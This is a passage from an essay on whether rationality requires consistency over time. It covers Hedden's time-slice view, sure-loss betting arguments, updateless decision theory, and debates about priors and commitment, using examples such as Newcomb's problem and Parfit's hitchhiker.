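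One of his reasons for the view comes from puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine in New York scans a woman, destroys her body and builds two exact copies of her, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she has become either of them, both or neither. If the copy in Los Angeles then learns something, we can work out what she should believe from her evidence alone, without settling that dispute. But if a rule tells people to keep their beliefs in line with their own earlier ones, we have to settle it first, because we need to know whose earlier beliefs were hers.

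His other reason is that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present mental state. He borrows an example from Frank Arntzenius. A coin toss decides whether a traveller reaches Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, the guardians will replace her memory of the journey with a false memory of the mountains. She goes by the mountains and is rightly sure of this while she is there. Once she arrives, she should think there is only a 50% chance that she came that way, because she would have the same memory either way. Under Bayes's rule she would not become less sure, since she has learnt nothing new about her route. Hedden would replace it with a rule that her beliefs should match what her present evidence supports.

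### A sure loss

The main argument for consistency over time is that without it, a person can make a series of choices that each look good to her but together are certain to leave her worse off. David Lewis used such a series to argue that people should update by Bayes's rule. Hedden gives a numerical version, which a horse race can illustrate.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance of rain before the race, and a 75% chance that the favourite will win if it rains. But if it rains, she will lower that 75% to 65% for no good reason. Before anyone knows the weather, a bookmaker offers her a cent to take two bets. Bet 1 is void if it stays dry; if it rains, she wins $25 if the favourite wins and loses $75 if it doesn't. Bet 2 wins her $5 if it rains and costs her $5 if it doesn't. Both bets are fair by her own probabilities, so the cent makes them worth taking. If it rains, he offers her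 another cent to take Bet 3, which costs her $35 if the favourite wins and pays her $65 if it loses. That bet is also fair at 65%, so she takes it.

| What happens | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Total, without the cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays dry | $0 | −$5 | none | −$5 |
| It rains and the favourite wins | $25 | $5 | −$35 | −$5 |
| It rains and the favourite loses | −$75 | $5 | $65 | −$5 |

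Suppose the bookmaker offers Bet 3 only to people who have taken the first two bets. A sophisticated bettor, who predicts her own later choices, sees that she would take Bet 3 if it rained, so accepting the first two bets would cost her $5 whatever happened. She refuses them and loses nothing, although she would still change her probabilities for no good reason.

She can't protect herself this way if he will offer her Bet 3 on a wet day regardless. By her present probabilities, Bet 3 is worth 0.75 × (−$35) + 0.25 × $65 = −$10, and there is an even chance that it will rain and she will take it. Refusing the first two bets therefore leaves her with an expected loss of about $5. Those bets work like insurance against her own later mistake. They make the loss certain but give her an extra cent, so she accepts them.

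Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, describes a similar trap for someone whose values change. He adapts Parfit's example of the young Russian, here a left-winger of 20 who will inherit $100,000 at 60. The Russian can sign a binding contract to give $50,000 of it to the left. He knows that by 60 he will be just as firmly on the right and able to give $50,000 to the right. The two gifts would cancel out. Suppose that at either age he values each $50,000 he keeps at 50, a gift to his own side at 80 and a gift to the other side at −80.

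| What he gives | Value to him at 20 | Value to him at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| $50,000 to the left only | 130 | −30 |
| $50,000 to the right only | −30 | 130 |
| $50,000 to each | 0 | 0 |

At age 20, he gains 30 by signing, whatever his older self will do. At age 60, he gains 30 by giving to the right, whatever his younger self did. So he makes both gifts, although at both ages he would rather have made neither. Being sophisticated doesn't help, because at 20 he already knows he will make the second gift.

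### Why Hedden thinks nobody made a mistake

Someone might argue that preferences like these must be irrational because a person who has them cannot do everything he ought to do. The Russian ought to make each gift, since each is the better choice when he makes it, but he also ought not to make both.

Hedden replies that "ought" applies only to a person's options, and that her options are the decisions she can make at that moment. His example is a hiker at a flooded creek who is strong enough to ford it but seriously doubts that she is. It would be strange to call her irrational for looking for another crossing. She can choose only whether to decide to ford it, and given her doubts that would be a bad decision. The Russian at 20 has even less control over what he will do at 60. He can decide now never to give to the right, but if he expects to ignore that decision, making it achieves nothing.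 So none of his selves had the pair of gifts as an option, and each chose correctly among the options it had.

Hedden compares the two selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each prisoner does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both are worse off than if neither had. People don't usually conclude that the prisoners acted irrationally as a pair. The comparison doesn't depend on the selves being selfish, since the bettor's earlier and later selves want the same money for the same person and still lose $5 because they disagree about the horse.

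He also points out that philosophers do not apply the sure-loss argument consistently. In one puzzle, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to someone one after another. She goes to hell if she eats infinitely many and to heaven if she eats only finitely many. No single slice can change whether the total is finite or infinite, so each slice is worth eating, and she ends up in hell. Few philosophers conclude from this that it is irrational to want more apple.

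This defence does not cover a case in which the Russian at 20 could settle what he would do at 60 just by deciding, and knew it. He ought then to decide to give only to the left, and it would be irrational to sign the contract and leave the rest open. Hedden also mentions another possible lesson of these cases, that a rational person must be able to bind her later selves by her decisions. Suppose a professor turns down an invitation to write an article, which she would like to have written, because she knows she would never get round to it. Hedden thinks she decides correctly, but may still deserve criticism for being unable to control her later selves. If the same criticism applied to the vow, it would apply to the 20-year-old, who failed to bind her successor, and would give the 40-year-old no reason to pay.

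### DiGiovanni against updatelessness

The bettor would have avoided her loss by updating properly, but under UDT an agent doesn't update at all. DiGiovanni uses Hedden's view to argue against this. He considers Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, in which the earlier self wants the later one to leave the $1,000. If the earlier self can bind the later one to do so, she should, but she doesn't need UDT to justify that. If she only intends it, the later self still has to decide when she sees the money. DiGiovanni compares forming an intention to endorsing a social norm, because endorsing a norm doesn't oblige anyone else to follow it.

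People often follow through on intentions they no longer feel like acting on, such as going to the gym or keeping a secret. DiGiovanni answers that the later self has her own reasons in these cases. She finds it easier to exercise than to turn back once she has worked up the will to go, and her conscience would trouble her if she told the secret. But he finds it hard to imagine looking at the open boxes and feeling worse about taking both, especially if they contained whatever he cares about most instead of money.

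Supporters of UDT often say that rationality is about winning, and that agents who leave the small box win. DiGiovanni asks from whose point of view they win. The earlier self does well if the predictor expects her later self to leave the $1,000. The later self can already see that the large box is full, so she does better by taking both.

A supporter of UDT might reply that she is choosing a policy rather than an act, and that leaving the small box is the policy that earns the most. According to DiGiovanni, this begs the question. The policy earns the most only under a prior that treats the contents of the boxes as unknown, but the later self knows what they contain, so she would need some other reason to judge by that prior. A supporter could then ask why only the later self's point of view should count. DiGiovanni sees no independent justification for any other, but someone who doesn't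 share his starting point has no reason to be persuaded by that.

He accepts that an earlier self may have good reason to convince herself that updatelessness is rational, because her later self will then act as she wishes. But this justifies updatelessness only where an earlier self stood to gain. The woman whom Omega asks for $100 had an earlier self who would have agreed to pay if she had heard of the game in time. Some people also use updatelessness to settle what someone should infer from the fact that she exists, or from which of several identical people she might be, but in those cases there was no earlier self to want the commitment.

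DiGiovanni also worries that people mistake intentions for commitments. Someone who only intended to leave the $1,000, and could have taken it, gives up the money without the benefit of having been bound.

### Why not simply pay?

Carlsmith uses Parfit's hitchhiker to present the other side. If he were stranded in the desert, he would gladly strap on a bomb that would blow off his arm in the city unless he paid the driver. He would then have an obvious reason to pay, and the driver would take him. But the bomb is expensive, and he may not have one or know how to make one. He asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay, and why his life should depend on having such a device when he could learn to make commitments and keep them.

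DiGiovanni answers by comparing the hitchhiker at the bank to her mother, who values her child's survival as much as the child does. In this scenario, the mother finds the hitchhiker and the driver in the city, and the driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. It would be odd to ask why she doesn't burn it, since her child is already safe. DiGiovanni thinks the hitchhiker is in the same position, because the hitchhiker wants what her earlier self wanted and already has it.

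This shows that sharing the earlier self's aims isn't enough to give the later self a reason to pay. But the comparison leaves out the prediction. The driver helped the hitchhiker because he foresaw she would pay, while nothing in the mother's story suggests that the child's rescuer was counting on her to burn the money. If he had rescued the child only because he foresaw she would burn it, an updateless mother would do so. So the comparison is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks the prediction matters.

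The two sides are closer than they look, because a commitment can work even if the person remains able to break it. A reader suggested to Carlsmith that someone who has really committed herself has nothing left to decide in the city. Carlsmith replied that people don't usually think of commitment this way, and that keeping a promise is still a choice. Suppose the hitchhiker has trained herself to hate breaking her word. At the bank she would rather pay than feel that she had cheated, so even on Hedden's view she should pay. The two sides disagree only about someone who feels no such reluctance.

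Carlsmith suspects that much of the remaining disagreement is about words. Both sides agree that it is better to be the kind of person who pays, and that anyone who can credibly commit to paying should make the commitment. They disagree about whether to call the payment rational or an irrational act that comes from a disposition worth having. He concedes that the payer breaks an attractive principle, which the philosopher William MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs. It requires people to choose the best option when they know exactly what each one would give them.

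But he warns that anyone who finds this principle decisive may have to give up taking only the opaque box in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, as well as paying the driver. A friend who could see into the opaque box would tell you, whatever it contained, that taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 richer than taking one. If you take only one, you ignore advice that you knew in advance, which is hard to justify if you would find the same advice decisive once you could see into the box yourself.

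Another argument for UDT is that its followers have less reason to rewrite themselves. A causal decision theorist who expects to meet the driver would, if she could, turn herself into someone who pays, whereas an updateless agent is already someone who pays. One of Carlsmith's readers imagines two causal decision theorists, Alice and Bob, who agree to commit at once to the best response in every problem of this kind. After a lot of mathematics, they end up with something like an updateless theory, without doubting that CDT is correct. It seems odd that following the true theory of rational choice would mean replacing it.

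However, Carlsmith's example of being paid to believe that Paris is in Ohio shows that it can be worthwhile to become mistaken. He suggests that the argument might be stronger if it used only changes that bring benefits in a wide range of situations. Even then, the argument applies to an agent who can keep the same aims. At 20, the woman might have chosen to be someone who always kept her vows, but by 40 that choice would seem worthwhile to her only if she still wanted what it protected.

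The gains from a predictable policy can be very large. In another of Carlsmith's cases, aliens want to enslave humanity, but they will stay away if they predict that someone with a button would destroy the world if she saw them invade. Suppose she values freedom at 100, slavery at 10 and destruction at 0, and the aliens predict her choice correctly 90% of the time. A policy of pressing the button is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, while not pressing it is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19. Carlsmith notes that people who control nuclear weapons face much the same problem.

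To get the 90, she must be someone who really would press the button. One time in ten the aliens invade anyway, and she then has to destroy the world to carry out a threat that has already failed. On Hedden's view, she should build a machine in advance that would press the button automatically, if she can and thinks the risk is worth taking. But if the choice is still hers when the aliens arrive, she should not press it.

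### Plans that are rational to choose but not to carry out

Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, distinguishes plans that are rational to choose from plans that are rational to carry out. A plan is rational to choose if someone who could settle the whole plan in advance, certain of following it, could rationally settle on it. It is rational to carry out if she could rationally take each step when she comes to it. Schwarz argues that under CDT a plan can be rational in one of these senses but not the other, even for someone whose basic desires stay the same, who updates by Bayes's rule and who knows that she will choose rationally. The woman with the vow is not such a person, because her basic desires change.

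His example comes from Arif Ahmed, who offered it as an objection to CDT. It is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque one holds $100 if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take it alone. After choosing, but before looking inside, she must bet on whether the predictor was right about her choice. If she bets that he was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that he was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25.

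| Plan | He expected her to take one box | He expected her to take both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet that he was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet that he was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet that he was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet that he was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

When a causal decision theorist comes to bet, she is almost certain that the predictor was right, so she bets that he was. Knowing this in advance, she can rationally take one box and expect $125. Yet she also knows that the last plan would pay $50 more than taking one box and betting that he was right, whatever he predicted. If she were choosing a whole plan, she therefore couldn't settle on the one she is about to carry out.

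Ahmed takes this to undermine the usual case for CDT, which is that one should never choose an act when another is sure to do better. Schwarz replies that the case for CDT concerns what the agent can control. At the first step, the agent can't control her later bet, and should treat it like somebody else's act. Looking at the choice as a plan makes it seem that she controls both steps at once.

In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz adds the option of tossing a coin to decide between one box and both. The predictor can foresee that she will toss it but not how it will land. The only plan she can now rationally choose is to toss the coin and bet that he was wrong, which is worth $75 on average. If she chooses one step at a time, she still gets $125. So if she could bind her later self, she would do better not to, because the predictor is more likely to leave $100 for someone who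 can't settle both steps together.

That result is awkward for anyone who thinks more control over one's later selves is always an advantage. But the conflict arises because CDT treats the prediction as fixed when it compares plans. An evidential or updateless agent expects the prediction to match her choice, so for her the first plan is worth about $125 and the last about −$25. She chooses the first plan and carries it out. Schwarz's examples therefore show that causal decision theorists shouldn't treat dynamic consistency as a test of rationality, but they don't show that everyone else should reject the test too.

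### Why consistency still seems to be required

Undoing one's own choices can look foolish, as when someone pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple, then pays another nickel to swap it back. This is puzzling if Hedden and Schwarz are right. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, tries to explain why it looks foolish without assuming that one self has to answer to another.

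He compares two game shows. On the first, a contestant knows that one box contains a beach holiday and the other a skiing holiday. She puts a $50 voucher in whichever box she likes and then immediately chooses a box to take home. She slightly prefers the beach, so she puts the voucher in that box, which is sensible if she thinks she will probably still prefer the beach a moment later. Then she starts thinking about the slopes and takes the skiing holiday without the voucher.

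On the second show, the contestant would rather stay on a ranch than go on a cruise, but doesn't know which box holds which. Everybody knows there is a five in six chance that the ranch holiday is in box B, so she puts the voucher there. The ranch holiday turns out to be in box A, and she takes it without the voucher. Both contestants could have had $50 in addition to the holiday they chose, but the first looks irrational and the second only unlucky.

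Doody's explanation is that the first contestant could have hidden what went wrong. If she had taken the beach holiday, everyone would have assumed that she had wanted it all along. The second contestant had no way to hide her bad luck. People depend on cooperating with others, and they prefer partners who are predictable and don't often lose bets. He thinks this has led us to want a flattering and believable story about our own lives. We want it for its own sake, even when nobody is watching, much as people enjoy the sweetness of a sweetener with no calories. So the first contestant's desire for such a story at that moment gave her a reason to take the beach holiday, and she may have been irrational to ignore it.

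This also explains why some changes of mind are easier to forgive. In a case Doody takes from Sartre, a student leaves his sick mother to fight the Nazis, completes his basic training, then changes his mind and goes home. It would have been better to stay with her from the start, but few people would call him irrational. The decision matters too much for him to worry about looking consistent. Months have also passed, and memories of earlier plans fade. The choice may also change his values so deeply that he no longer wants his old decisions to fit his story.

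The woman's values have changed in a similar way over twenty years, so Doody's account implies that she has little reason of this kind to keep her vow. She might have more if she still had friends who remembered her making the vow and admired her for it.

Doody cites psychological evidence that people care about appearing consistent, but he calls his account of how they came to care speculative. The account also fits the bettor at the races badly, because she seems irrational even if we stipulate that she wants only money and doesn't care what anyone, including herself, thinks of her. Doody answers that we shouldn't fully trust our intuitions about people so unlike us, and he leaves open whether there are norms across time after all.

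## Which earlier viewpoint to keep, and how much of it

If Hedden and DiGiovanni are wrong, and an agent should sometimes choose as an earlier self would have wanted, she still has to decide which earlier self's viewpoint to use. She has many earlier selves, and they knew different things.

Using an earlier viewpoint lets her coordinate more of her choices. Suppose Omega tosses one coin on Monday and another on Tuesday, then makes its usual offer about each on Wednesday. It asks her for $100 if the coin landed tails, and gives her $10,000 if it landed heads and she would have paid on tails. From Sunday's viewpoint she doesn't know either result, so she pays whenever Omega asks. From Monday night's viewpoint she knows the first result, so she pays only for the second coin. From Wednesday's viewpoint she knows both and pays for neither. By Sunday's probabilities, these policies are worth $9,900,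 $4,950 and $0.

But Sunday's self also knew the least. If she was badly mistaken about Omega, or about anything else relevant, the policy she would have chosen may be poor.

### Between updating and never updating

Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) is about this tension. Soto was answering people who expected superintelligent AIs to avoid conflict with one another simply by being updateless, but most of the argument applies to any agent. At one extreme, an agent settles on a policy now and never revises it. At the other, she updates on everything she learns, as followers of CDT and EDT usually do. Countless agents fall in between, updating on some facts and not on others. They can't all be ranked by how updateless they are, since one might ignore how coins land but update on what she hears about Omega, while another does the reverse.

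Learning usually helps an agent act well, but responding to what she learns can also make her easy to exploit. Soto illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. A driver who waits to see what the other does can avoid a crash by swerving if he dares. But if he knows she will do that, he will dare, and she will have to give way. If she had committed to daring whatever he did, he might have swerved. However, if both drivers reason this way, they may both commit to daring before they have thought much about each other, and crash.

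Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, assign payoffs to a version of the game in which the other driver moves first and can predict perfectly what she would do. She gets 0 if he swerves and she dares, −1 if she swerves after he dares, and −10 if they crash. He normally swerves if he predicts that she would dare, and dares if he predicts that she would swerve, but there is a chance p that he is reckless and will dare whatever he predicts. A policy of daring is worth −10p, while a policy of swerving when he dares is worth −1, so daring is better only if p is below 10%. An updateless agent whose prior puts p at 5% will dare, and one whose prior puts it at 20% will swerve.

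Because of this dependence on the prior, Soto doubts that any point between the extremes is best for every agent. The driver has to decide how far her action should depend on the other driver's before she sees what he does, and different beliefs favour different answers. She can't avoid this by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would depend on everything she had learnt.

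Soto also considers which agents would last longer. An agent who stakes everything on her prior is like a gambler who bets her whole fortune whenever the odds favour her, and she may be ruined sooner than a more cautious agent. But an agent who always adapts to others may lose most of what she has to people who exploit her. Soto is unsure which effect would be larger.

### Learning without updating

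Some readers thought this made updateless agents sound afraid of information. One of Soto's readers describes someone who presses a red button when she sees a red light and a blue button when she sees a blue one. CDT, EDT and UDT could all recommend this, and an updateless agent who does it is using what she sees. Dai's algorithm learns about the urn in the same way. For an updateless agent, learning means reacting to news as her earlier self would have wished. She can always act as she would have without the news, so the reader concludes that information should never hurt her.

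Soto accepts most of this. An updateless agent can still learn about the other driver. She decides in advance whether that news will affect what she does, and she could even decide to respond to all news as an updating agent would. But she can't change her mind later about which way of responding is best, so if her prior was wrong about that, nothing she learns will correct it.

The readers' defence therefore works by the standards of the prior. By those standards, an updateless agent never does worse for having more information, but how well she does in the actual world depends on how good her prior was.

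### What a bad prior costs

Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes an updateless agent whose prior gives a 50% chance that she will end up in Lizard World. The lizards there greatly reward anyone whose policy is to behave like an agent who updates. If the reward is large enough, she will refuse to pay Omega on Earth, even though she can see that there are no lizards there to reward her.

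This can become expensive. In one variation, her prior gives a 1% chance to a world in which lizards pay $1 million to anyone they predict would burn $100 a year for 50 years if living on Earth. By that prior, the policy of burning the money is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 − 0.99 × $5,000 = $5,050, so an updateless agent on Earth burns $5,000 over her lifetime. If the right probability for that world were one in a million, the same policy would be worth about −$4,999. An updating agent keeps her money once she sees that she is on Earth.

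More evidence doesn't help the updateless agent, because the policy already specifies what she should do on Earth. Another morning without lizards only confirms that this part of the policy still applies. To do better, she would have to reject the 1%, and UDT gives her no way to do that. Demski points out that an agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world she is in, and a broad prior will give some weight to many strange worlds, so even a sensible agent could start with a prior like this one.

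An imaginary opponent in Demski's essay objects that UDT passes up the act that is best in the moment only when there is a good reason, such as a larger gain elsewhere. Demski replies that what counts as a reason under the prior may not be a good reason. The opponent responds that an agent must trust her own prior, and Demski answers that people don't know exactly what their priors are. If we were building a machine to be updateless on our behalf and had narrowed our own prior down to two candidates, we would want the machine to find out which was right rather than give both equal weight for ever. Demski thinks we should treat ourselves the same way. We don't want a prior so broad that we make sacrifices for worlds we don't believe in, or one so well informed that it rules out bargains we would endorse.

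One possible compromise is to let the viewpoint move forward. Suppose Omega tosses a single coin, which lands tails, and then asks an agent for $100 every week. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000 for each week in which it predicted she would have paid. Under UDT, if paying once is worthwhile, so is paying every week for the rest of her life, provided she can afford it. If she instead always uses the viewpoint she had a year ago, she pays about $5,200 over the first year and then stops, because by then that viewpoint includes the result of the toss. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, she would keep paying, because her year-old viewpoint would never include the latest result.

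This agent meets a condition that Demski calls Eventual Learning, which lets her delay updating on a fact but requires her to update on every fact eventually. This makes her dynamically inconsistent, because before the toss she would have wanted to bind herself to keep paying after the first year. The length of the delay is also arbitrary, and Demski stops short of endorsing Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality.

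Demski also sketches a compromise based on bargaining. Suppose Omega will ask only five times about the one coin, and the agent starts with $500. Her heads self and her tails self agree on the policy that maximises the product of their final amounts, a standard model of a fair bargain. If she never pays, the product is 500 × 500 = 250,000. If she pays once, it is 10,500 × 400 = 4.2 million. Paying twice gives 20,500 × 300 = 6.15 million and paying three times gives 30,500 × 200 = 6.1 million, so she pays twice and then refuses. Demski admits that the tails self gains nothing from this, so it would have to be part of some larger bargain.

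A prior can also leave out a possibility. In another version of Chicken from Macé and colleagues, the agent has never thought of reckless drivers, and expects the other driver to swerve because she is committed to daring. When he dares, it occurs to her for the first time that he may be reckless. A closed-minded agent keeps to her original policy and may crash, while an open-minded agent asks what probability she should have given to reckless drivers at the start. If she answers one half, daring would have been worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves.

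However, an ordinary driver who foresees this can dare on purpose, to make her think of reckless drivers and give way. She then gets −1, where a closed-minded agent would have got 0. Macé and colleagues think this loss is worth accepting, since swerving is the better policy by her improved prior. They leave open whether an agent should be open-minded about her values too.

### Facts that an agent could have worked out

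A logically updateless agent does not update on facts she has computed, as well as on what she has observed. Suppose Omega makes the same offer about the trillionth digit of pi, with odd in place of tails. Before she computes the digit, she thinks odd and even equally likely, so a policy of paying is worth as much as it was for the coin. If she is logically updateless, she still pays after computing the digit and finding that it is odd.

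Paying over the digit is harder to accept than paying over a coin toss, because the coin could have landed heads but the digit could never have been even. Yet her reason for wanting to be someone who pays may be the same in both cases. A comment on Chris_Leong's *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* (2018) adds that if an agent commits herself after very little calculation, even a predictor with little computing power can predict what she will do.

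An idealised agent who learns only by observation can choose a complete policy at the start, so her later selves only have to look up what to do and never need to be cleverer than she was. This doesn't work for facts learned by computation, because her later selves will have proved things that she can't yet prove or, in some cases, even state. She would have to choose a program or a way of thinking for them, and trust it without being able to foresee what it will recommend. Comparing policies also takes calculation, which may teach her some of the facts she meant to leave out. *Open problem* suggests using a prior over logical statements that is sparse enough to compute but detailed enough for choosing policies, though nobody had one when the problem was posed.

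In 2024, Demski knew of no theorem showing that an updateless agent would not want to rewrite itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch results of this kind for several versions of UDT. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, however, the proof for UDT 1.0 assumes that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Real agents have to compute those consequences, so the proof doesn't cover them.

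A simpler response is to be updateless about the physical world and to update on logic. One of Demski's readers recommends something like this. The woman would pay Omega in the coin case but refuse in the digit case, although she once gave both the same odds. Soto criticises a similar proposal, arguing that there is no sharp line between computing something and observing it. If the woman looks up the digit in a table, for instance, she has observed what somebody else computed. Soto allows that this may not matter in practice.

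### A rule that is best until the data arrive

Statisticians face a version of this problem with real data. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* examines rules that minimise worst-case regret. Regret is how far a rule is expected to fall short of what someone who knew the truth would achieve. Suppose doctors are comparing two treatments that either succeed or fail, and assign each patient to one by coin toss. Under the rule, they score each treatment by its number of successes minus half the number of patients who received it, then choose the treatment with the higher score.

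Now suppose the old treatment works for 550 of 1,000 patients and the new one for 99 of 100. The old one scores 550 − 500 = 50 and the new one 99 − 50 = 49, so the rule selects the old treatment, although its success rate is 55% and the new one's is 99%. According to the paper, every prior that supports the rule in the worst case gives probability one to the two success rates differing by about 2.3 percentage points, whereas they differ by 44 points in the data.

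The rule can still be optimal beforehand because coin tosses would almost never put 1,000 patients in one group and 100 in the other. When the groups are the same size, the rule selects the treatment with the higher success rate. Bad advice in a very rare case barely lowers the expected benefit calculated in advance, but a doctor who has these data is in that rare case.

Milder versions occur in practice. The paper applies the rule to an experiment with 500 men in Saudi Arabia, which told half of them how many other men supported women working outside the home. Each man could then sign his wife up for a job-matching service or take a cash bonus. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 men who got the information signed up, against 1 of the 16 who didn't. Providing the information scores −8 and withholding it scores −7, so the rule would withhold it. The rule would also withhold it in 17 other subgroups,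 some of them overlapping, where a conventional test at the 5% or 10% level favours providing it.

This shows that a policy can be optimal in advance, by a standard many statisticians respect, even though a later self has no convincing reason to follow it. It doesn't refute UDT, because the rule isn't the best policy under a prior the statistician actually holds.

*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* proposes that the statistician first work out what she would find reasonable after each possible set of data, and then build her decision rule from those answers. She plans as a sophisticated chooser does, fitting her earlier plan to her later judgement, whereas UDT has the later self fit her act to the earlier plan. Both approaches are dynamically consistent, so consistency alone doesn't settle which self should defer to the other.

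### Old wishes and new evidence

An earlier self can be wrong about what would serve her own wishes, as Alex was about play pumps. Suppose that at 20, Alex thought there was a 95% chance that the charity did good, worth 10 a year, and a 5% chance that it did harm, worth −30 a year. A policy of always giving is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8 a year. If evidence of any harm would appear at once, giving until it appeared would be worth 9.5 a year. The advantage is smaller if the evidence takes ten years to appear, but stopping is still better than continuing once it does. So an updateless Alex stops giving at 30 without abandoning the 20-year-old's viewpoint.

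If it had never occurred to Alex at 20 that a well-meant charity could do harm, the vow would have made no exception for harmful charities. A closed-minded Alex might then keep paying, while an open-minded Alex would ask what the 20-year-old should have vowed with that possibility in mind, and would stop. Closed-mindedness has no benefit here, since no rival is trying to exploit Alex's willingness to reconsider.

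One of Chen's readers proposes a more general test. Two people can agree to drop a promise between them if they both come to think it's a bad idea. The reader says a promise to your past self lapses once you decide it's a bad idea, because whatever convinced you would have convinced her too. The reader adds that anyone who wants to bind a future self is asking that self to disregard new evidence, but Alex's policy binds a future self and still makes an exception for evidence.

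Chen answers with the example of a promise he made last week to go to the gym. This morning he feels lazy, and his lazy self thinks breaking the promise would be a good idea, but Chen doubts this shows that his past self would agree. The reader replies that even the lazy self probably doesn't think laziness is a good reason to break the promise, whereas he would think a fire at the gym was a good reason.

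The test can handle this case if Chen is careful about what he tells his past self. Suppose that last week he valued a visit at 10, and would have excused himself only if the discomfort exceeded that. This morning the discomfort would be 6, but it feels like 12 because it is so close. If his past self learnt that it would be 6, he would tell Chen to go. If Chen had a fever and the discomfort would be 15, his past self would let him stay in bed. The difficulty is that Chen is describing the discomfort while wanting to stay in bed. The reader accepts that only the present self can judge what the past self would have said.

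The woman with the vow has no evidence to offer her 20-year-old self. She could say that she no longer cares about the cause, but that would hardly persuade the 20-year-old, who vowed to give for life whether or not she went on caring. So the vow hasn't lapsed by the reader's test.

She might reply that the 20-year-old would also have lost interest after living through the next twenty years, which is certainly true, because she did live through them. But if a person's whole history counts as persuasion, every earlier self agrees with the later one, and Chen can skip the gym because anyone who had woken up as he did would feel lazy. If only evidence counts, a change in basic values can never release anyone, and a woman of 80 could be bound by a vow she made at ten. The test needs a way to tell which changes improve judgement, and the reader doesn't supply one.

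The same reader suspects that the test may fail for whole societies, since their values can change because the people who held the old ones died, without anyone being persuaded. The woman's change of values seems closer to this than to Alex's discovery, because nobody argued her out of the cause.

Choosing a viewpoint further back or nearer to the present doesn't solve her problem either. When an agent's aims stay the same, she can use them to compare what she gains by coordinating with what she loses by ignoring what she has learnt. The woman's two selves would make that comparison differently. She can still use evidence to work out what her old wish now requires. If the charity she chose at 20 turned out to be like Alex's, her younger self would want the money to go to a better one serving the same cause. But evidence doesn't determine how much weight she should give the corrected wish,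 and Pettigrew thinks that rationality leaves that largely up to her.
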